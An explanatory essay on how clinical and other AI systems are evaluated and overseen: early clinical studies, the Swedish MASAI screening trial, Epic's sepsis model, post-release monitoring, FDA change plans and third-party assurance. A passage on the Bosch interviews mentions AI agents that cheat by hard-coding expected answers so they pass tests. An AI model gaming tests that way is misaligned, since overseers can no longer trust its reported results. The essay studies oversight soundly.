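In a small supervised release, staff see the AI's output for the first time and may act on it. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting this kind of early study of AI that supports clinical decisions. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 151 experts helped develop it, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones.

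Suppose the hospital tries the warning tool on one ward for three months, with 300 admissions. About six patients will deteriorate, and the tool will raise about 35 alarms, about 30 of them false. Six patients are far too few to show whether the tool saves lives, but the hospital can learn a good deal from 35 alarms about how nurses use it. The table paraphrases the DECIDE-AI reporting items on users and errors and fills them in with invented results.

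| What to report | Example from the ward |
|---|---|
| Who the users were and how they learned to use the tool | 22 of the 25 nurses took a half-hour course, but three agency nurses did not |
| How much they used it, and whether they used it as intended | Nurses opened 31 of the 35 alarms; the other four sounded during shift changes |
| How often they agreed with it, and why they departed from it | They examined the patient after 24 alarms and dismissed seven from the screen, mostly for patients just back from surgery |
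| Errors by the model, the surrounding software or hardware, and the users, with causes and possible effects | The model missed one patient, two alarms arrived 40 minutes late, and one nurse silenced the wrong patient's alarm |
| Harm to patients, including indirect harm | One patient waited longer for pain relief while a nurse answered a false alarm |
| How easy the tool was to use, and how users' performance changed with practice | The typical response time fell from nine minutes in the first month to five in the third |
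| Changes to the tool during the study | The supplier fixed the delay in week five, and the team reports results before and after |

Separating the errors by source shows who has to fix them. If the team recorded only the time from prediction to response, the two late alarms would look like slow responses by nurses. The four unopened alarms have to be fixed in the handover procedure, and retraining the model wouldn't help.

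Agreement is harder to interpret. The seven dismissals may show good judgement or a dangerous habit, depending on what happened to those patients. Participants in the Ohio State nurse study couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the team should follow up every dismissed alarm and every patient who deteriorated without an alarm.

Supervision during a trial limits what the results can show. The ward will sensibly keep its existing rounds, so nurses will still find many of the patients the tool misses. If the hospital later drops the rounds to save time, the trial results will no longer apply, and the hospital should study that change separately.

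Two other guidelines cover the larger trials that follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI covers its report, which must state the skills users need, describe how they interact with the AI, and analyze errors.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The best example of a comparative trial is MASAI, which tested breast screening with AI against Sweden's standard procedure, where two radiologists read each mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

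The software, Transpara, first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms were each read by one radiologist instead of two. For every 100 women, that means 90 single readings and 10 double ones, or 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The researchers measured a reduction of 44%, so nearly all of it came from the rule for assigning readers, and hardly any from radiologists working faster.

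The arrangement could have harmed women in the AI group, most of whom lost their second reader. A clear drop in detection in the interim safety analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, would have been a reason to stop the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in both groups had false alarms.

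The final results also include interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
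| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the interval cancer rates from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the percentages from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The third row can be calculated from the first two. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, out of 7.95 including interval cancers, or 80.5%.

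Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial mainly tested whether the AI arrangement was non-inferior, meaning not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed beforehand. It passed that test, which is a good result for an arrangement that needs much less reading.

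The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. That screening would have found some of them at a later stage, so finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused problems, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of later screening rounds are still needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

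The trial validates this division of work between Transpara and radiologists, with radiologists like those who took part and the thresholds they used. It can't validate Transpara alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore doesn't support using the same software to clear low-risk women without a radiologist.

Other trials tested other ways of using AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). The same project tested AI as a third reader, with the two radiologists unaware of its results. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The Swedish workload figure does not apply there because there is no second reading to save. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*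 gives an average across three trials, with advice not to use it because the trials addressed different questions.

Results from wider use look similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women, and that it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of the gain, but both are useful evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on trial conditions.

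A hospital could test the warning tool in a similar way, but it would have to assign whole wards rather than individual patients, because a nurse who uses the tool for one patient can't easily ignore what they learned from it when caring for the next. Patients on the same ward also tend to have similar outcomes, so a hospital with eight wards would probably need to run the trial with other hospitals.

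### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, but the first large independent validation did not appear until 2021.

For that study, Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight alerted patients had the condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other independent studies have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model's performance varied by location from worse than chance to fairly good.

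One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the doctor may learn nothing new from a warning based on that order. In 2022 Epic released a second version that dealt with this problem and that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so the two could be compared directly on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right.

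The differences between sites were still large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert staff at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Even at its own setting, only 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model gave an early warning for about 42% of the total. (There is little time to warn anyone about a patient who is already septic within an hour of arrival.)

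Because the new version was already live, its alerts may have influenced the results. The researchers counted a patient as septic based partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which is reassuring. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that skips a silent trial before release may be unable to run one later.

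The study also measured only how well the scores pick out septic patients. It wasn't designed to show whether patients did better, whereas the Swedish trial compared women's outcomes under two ways of working. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What changes after release

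Evidence from before release goes out of date as the patients, the equipment, the nurses' habits and the model change. Monthly counts can reveal a problem, but sometimes slowly. With 1,000 admissions a month, about 20 patients deteriorate, and the warning tool should flag 18 of them. Suppose the hospital reviews the tool whenever it flags 15 or fewer of these patients in a month. If nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger a review in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the tool's true detection rate has fallen to 75%, the chance of a review is 59% each month, so the hospital will probably notice within two months. If the rate has fallen only to 85%, the monthly chance is 17%, and the average wait is about six months.

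Other signals are available sooner. The tool normally raises about 116 alarms a month, or about 27 a week, so a week with none or with 80 is a good reason to make a phone call. The hospital can also check daily how many blood results are missing and weekly how many alarms nurses act on.

A tool that helps patients can also appear less accurate in the records. Suppose nurses respond so quickly that they prevent half of the 18 flagged patients from needing intensive care. The records then show 11 transfers, of which the tool flagged nine. That is 82%, below the 85% target, and the nine patients who avoided intensive care appear as false alarms. If the supplier retrained the model on those records, it would rate similar patients as low risk. The hospital therefore needs someone to review the charts of patients who were flagged and then treated, and should compare total transfers and deaths with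 those from before the tool was introduced.

When a figure crosses its limit, the hospital doesn't have to repeat everything. The tests it needs depend on the cause.

| What has changed | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| A new laboratory analyser | Component tests on recent results, then a short silent run if the tool can safely be switched off |
| Nurses act on fewer alarms, though the model performs as before | Interviews and another small supervised study |
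| The supplier offers a new version | A silent run beside the current version, then a release on one ward |
| The hospital wants to use the tool for children | All the steps from the silent trial onwards, because this is a new use |

In serious cases the hospital should switch the tool off while it investigates, so someone has to keep the procedure for the old rounds usable. Many papers recommend that organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how they do this in practice.

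### Change plans under US device rules

Medical regulators used to deal mostly with products that stayed the same after approval. If a supplier needed a new approval each time it retrained a model, it might leave a worsening model in place to avoid the paperwork. If it could change the model freely, the original approval would soon have little bearing on the model in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree on changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which they submit with their application to sell the device. After approval, the manufacturer can make the changes that the plan covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other changes may still need a new application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change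 Control Plan* (August 2025).

A plan has three parts, which Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. For the warning tool, they might look like this:

- the planned changes: the supplier may retrain the model once a year on recent records and move the alarm threshold within a stated range, but may not add children or new kinds of data
- the method for developing, testing and introducing them: each new version must meet the original targets on records that played no part in its training, and hospitals receive notice before it goes live
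- an assessment of their impact: a lower threshold could tire nurses with false alarms, so the supplier will limit the number per shift and restore the old version if hospitals exceed it

The targets have to be in the plan before the new version exists, for the same reason teams set pass marks before a test.

A supplier can follow its plan exactly and still miss a change in how well staff and the system perform together. Suppose that the old and new versions both flag 90% of deteriorating patients, but the old one nearly always caught those with heart failure and the new one often misses them. The two versions look equally good on stored records, but nurses who have learned to rely on the alarm for heart patients will now miss some who are deteriorating. The supplier could guard against this by counting the patients whom the old version caught and the new one misses, and by warning hospitals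 about any group that is overrepresented among them.

The plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital buys a new analyser or cuts its night staff, the model stays as the FDA approved it, and the hospital itself has to notice that the evidence for the model no longer applies there.

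## Interviews, document checks and outside review

Most evidence about an AI system comes from people with a stake in it. The supplier tests the model, and the hospital that paid for it counts the alarms. An outside assessor, who neither built the system nor runs it, can check how well that evidence stands up. The assessor reads the records (including the safety case, if there is one), interviews the people involved and repeats some of the tests. For the hospital's imaginary warning tool, the checks might look like this:

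| Claim | Records | Interview | Repeated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags 90% of deteriorating patients | The test report, and a log of who could see the test data | Ask the developers how many versions they tried | Run the frozen model on the same records, then on new ones |
| Nurses return to their old rounds if the tool fails | The ward procedure and the drill reports | Ask a night nurse what happened the last time the tool stopped | Hold an unannounced drill |
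| One named clinician answers for the alarm setting | The signed record of changes | Ask the clinician why the setting last changed | Pick five changes from the software's own log and look for the signatures |

The interviews matter because a complete document can still describe a procedure that nobody follows. If the ward manager says nurses resume their rounds within minutes, but a night nurse has never heard of the procedure, the assessor has found a problem that the drill reports may not show.

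Assessors rarely have time to read everything, so they take samples. If 10% of the entries in a log are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to detect careless record-keeping but a poor way to find a rare serious error. Assessors should also choose some records deliberately, such as those of patients who died after the tool rated them low risk.

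### How assurance differs from an audit

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on business accounting to distinguish "assurance" from "audit", terms people often use interchangeably. In the paper's usage, an auditor examines a system's results, usually after release, for failures to comply with rules. An assurance assessor, whose work can include an audit, also examines how the team produced those results, can start before there is a model, and works with the team to improve the system.

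The difference affects what an assessor can find. An auditor who tests the finished warning tool may find that it misses too many elderly patients. An assurance assessor who arrived a year earlier, while it was still cheap to collect more training records, might have asked why so few of them came from elderly patients.

### From interviews to a rating

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a full procedure for this kind of assessment in June 2026. The assessor starts by finding named people for six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities that the system affects. One person may have several roles.

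A responsibility matrix then sets out how much each role contributes at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the right entries depend on the system. For the warning tool, the cell for nurses at the testing stage might read "must take part", in which case an assessor who learns that no nurse did already has a finding.

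The interview protocol has general questions for everyone and specific ones for each role and stage. For example, leaders explain how they weighed benefits against risks, deployers explain how they would know when to withdraw the model, and end-users describe how they turn its output into a decision. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents.

The assessor then grades the system using a maturity matrix, a table that describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. On planning for harm, a hospital with no way to switch off the warning tool would be graded lagging, and one with an untested procedure for doing so would be graded basic. An intermediate grade would require a tested procedure, clear roles and automatic alerts. An industry-leading grade would also require live monitoring and full incident logs.

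The report template lists 41 topics, each with one grade for the process and another for the outcome, so a full assessment produces 82 grades. The assessor converts them into a rating for each stage:

| Grades within the stage | Rating |
|---|---|
| The assessor can't grade something for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
| At least one grade is lagging | 2: below the baseline expected in the industry |
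| None is lagging, but at least one is basic | 3: meets the baseline, but not best practice |
| All are intermediate or better | 4: meets best practice |

The system's overall rating is its lowest stage rating, so high scores elsewhere can't hide a serious weakness, as they can in a MAST total. This rule also discourages secrecy, because a supplier that withholds its test results can't get more than a 1.

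But taking the lowest grade makes the overall rating very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a system deserves at least "basic" on everything, and the assessor has a 1% chance of wrongly marking any one grade as lagging. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among 82 grades, and so of the system wrongly receiving a 2, is 1 − 0.99⁸², or about 56%. Missing paperwork also counts as much as a missing safety test. Buyers should therefore read the individual grades.

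The final report lists the roles interviewed, the material examined, the ratings and the recommended improvements. For each low rating, the assessor takes the recommendation from the description of the next level up, so the team has something specific to do.

The wording still needs work. In the rows on whether a team used people's input about data, modelling and testing, the description of the top grade says the team has *not* incorporated it. This is plainly a slip, but an assessor who followed it literally would give the top grade to a team that ignored this input.

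### Two trials and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems, with interviews of one to two hours. The first was a tool that a large private firm had used to tag business documents and speed up later processing. They interviewed four employees about it after the firm had abandoned it. The second, still in testing, was meant to improve how a large public agency allocates housing assistance. They interviewed seven people about it, including three end-users.

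The interviews about the tagging tool showed that leaders had pushed for it largely to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team hadn't adequately consulted the tool's intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and was never deployed.

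At the housing agency, an end-user wanted concrete information on the model's later effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and people struggled to recall decisions from the early stages. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can afford only one assessment should probably have it early, before people leave and money is spent. That is good advice for avoiding a pointless project, but an early assessment can't replace final validation, because the system isn't finished yet.

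Tests of the model alone would have missed most of these problems. However, the trials covered only half of the method. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documents from either organisation, so they couldn't check what people told them. Under their own rules, an assessor in that position would have to give both systems a rating of 1 for inadequate access.

The two cases also provide less independent support than they seem to. The team used the first case to design the maturity matrix, so only the second was a new test of it. The interviewers knew that the tagging tool had failed, and finding the causes of a failure is easier than predicting one. No end-users of the tagging tool or people in need of housing took part.

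The team also interviewed six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit, who gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most considered the framework comprehensive and easy to learn. Three warned that assessors might make errors, for instance because their skills or judgements differ. One found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business better.

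A test this small can show that the questions reveal real problems, but not how many problems the assessors missed, whether a second assessor would give the same grades, or whether systems improve afterwards. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. A simpler first step, as with expert reviews, would be to have two assessors grade the same system separately.

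### When people can't check fast enough

Many of the records an assessor reads document a human review. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) give reasons to check the reviews behind these records. In March and April 2026 they interviewed 18 senior practitioners, in fields from defence to banking, about using generative AI to write software or as part of a product. Those at enterprise software companies consistently said that people have to check AI output, and that this work is growing faster than they can do it.

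Suppose three engineers each spend 20 hours a week reviewing code. With 200 changes a week, they have 18 minutes for each one. If AI tools triple the number of changes, they have six minutes. A person approves every change in both cases, so an assessor who only checks the log for approvals will see no difference. The assessor could learn more by comparing review times with the size of the changes, or by planting a few known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

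Some interviewees use AI to check AI. An architect in telecommunications wants separate systems to produce code and the safeguards around it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't test their own work. Another practitioner looks for AI agents that cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. These checks are useful, but two models may miss the same errors, so somebody still has to measure how often that happens.

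One interviewee said that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but junior ones less effective, because juniors lack the knowledge to check its output. If companies train fewer juniors as a result, they will eventually have fewer people who can do reviews.

The strictest target in the study came from an architect of driver-assistance systems, who aims for fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need more than eight years, and the software would change many times in that period. The architect said the field doesn't yet have the methods to make such a case, and plans to gather evidence across four or five releases.

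Simple document checks can catch some failures. Engineers working on a $5 million underwater vehicle gave it more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, it went off course after the third obstacle and its fail-safe activated. An assessor who compared the date of the change with the date of the last test could have noticed that the tests had not been repeated.

Bosch and colleagues also disagree that a higher grade is always better. They describe organisations on eight scales, including how much authority the AI has, how the organisation checks it and how closely people oversee it, and propose that the checks match the authority. This seems right, since a document tagger doesn't need the safeguards of a self-driving car. Kim and colleagues' matrix, by contrast, gives every topic equal weight whatever the stakes.

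The study reports the experience and opinions of its interviewees, many of whom the researchers found through their own contacts. The researchers did not measure review times, so the claim that reviewers cannot keep up with the checking rests only on a common complaint in one part of the industry.

### The UK, the EU and the United States

The UK government is trying to build a profession of outside assessors. The technology department (DSIT)'s *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of that market. The government's plans include an £11 million innovation fund, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

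Progress since then has mostly been organisational. In June 2026 a consortium began work under BCS, the UK's chartered institute for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need, and a list of the information clients should give them. A certificate for individual assessors may follow, probably starting with auditors, but UK buyers can't ask for it yet.

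The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires a conformity assessment before a supplier puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, suppliers do this themselves by checking their quality management and technical documents against the Act. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. For AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices, a notified body checks the AI requirements as part of that assessment. The warning tool would probably belong to this last group.

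The Act originally applied these rules from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A supplier should confirm the date for its product before planning an assessment.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September, agreeing to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. By the end of December, each company should also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

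All these commitments are voluntary, and they set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a reasonable priority after the incidents of 2026.

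### Who pays, who gets access and who is qualified

The most common objection to outside review is that the company under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient, and can do it without lying by agreeing to a narrow scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the US accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality.

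Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships before the work starts, published methods, and independent checks on the assessors' own work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from such rules. The proposals are still sensible, but they don't remove the financial pressure. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator, an insurer or a group of buyers to choose the assessor, with the supplier paying into a common fund. Research on assurance has similar ties. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that helped fund Kim and colleagues' study.

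Access is a harder problem because companies have legitimate secrets, but some faults appear only in their internal records. For example, the supplier of the warning tool could publish its detection rate and leave out hospitals' complaints about late alarms. The UK consortium will consider both technical ways to give auditors access and government-backed guidelines on sharing information, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). Until such guidelines exist, a buyer has the most influence before signing the contract, when it can insist that an assessor of its choice be allowed to run the model and read the test logs. Every report should also list what the assessor asked for and didn't get.

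Common standards would make reports easier to compare, but standardising a poor test too early could make the reports consistent but wrong. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. It may be better to standardise the well-understood parts of assessment first, such as keeping test data away from developers, and revise the rest as methods improve.

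Some assessors already offer repeated testing. Desai describes a new service that combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is much better than a single certificate, but if the supplier updates an agent every month, two of every three versions go untested.

The shortage of qualified people affects all of these remedies. More than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in the UK, according to techUK, but the field has no agreed set of skills and no professional body. An assessor of the warning tool would need to understand machine learning, hospital work and the rules of evidence, and few individuals know all three. Teams can combine these skills, but they cost more. Reserving the fullest reviews for high-risk systems would use the available people better than giving every system a shallow review.

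Companies also need a reason to take part, and Kim and colleagues found that they currently have little incentive. They also worry that some organisations would use assurance for show. techUK is more optimistic and reports that investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly want evidence of assurance. It is a trade association with a role in the consortium, so it has an interest in the assurance market's growth. Even so, pressure from buyers is probably the best hope of getting companies to take part where the law doesn't require a review.

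### Do these schemes require evidence of joint performance?

None of these methods clearly requires a measurement of how well people and the AI do the job together. Kim and colleagues' framework comes closest. According to a note in its testing section, testing covers how end-users use the model, and the top grade requires a well-designed experiment with enough participants or cases. But the question to designers about how they measure the success of people and the model together is optional, to be asked if time permits. The framework also has no pass mark, so a team could earn a good grade for planning an experiment that then gave a disappointing result.

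The AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Suppliers must also test their systems against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Those measures could include how well the overseer and system perform together, but the Act doesn't explicitly require suppliers to show how often overseers catch the system's errors. A supplier might therefore try to satisfy the oversight requirement with a stop button, a manual and a warning about over-reliance.

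The UK roadmap aims to build a market and a profession, and leaves others to decide what each assessment covers. The commitments with set dates under the US accord concern models, internal controls and company boards. An auditor could find that a company had met them all without learning whether its model helps a nurse or an engineer make better decisions.

Buyers who want this evidence have to ask for it. The hospital could require the supplier to give an assessor each nurse's answers from its experiment, including those for cases where the tool was wrong. The assessor would recalculate the results and check that the nurses and patients in the experiment resembled the hospital's own. The assessor would also spend a night on a ward that already uses the tool to watch what happens when an alarm sounds.
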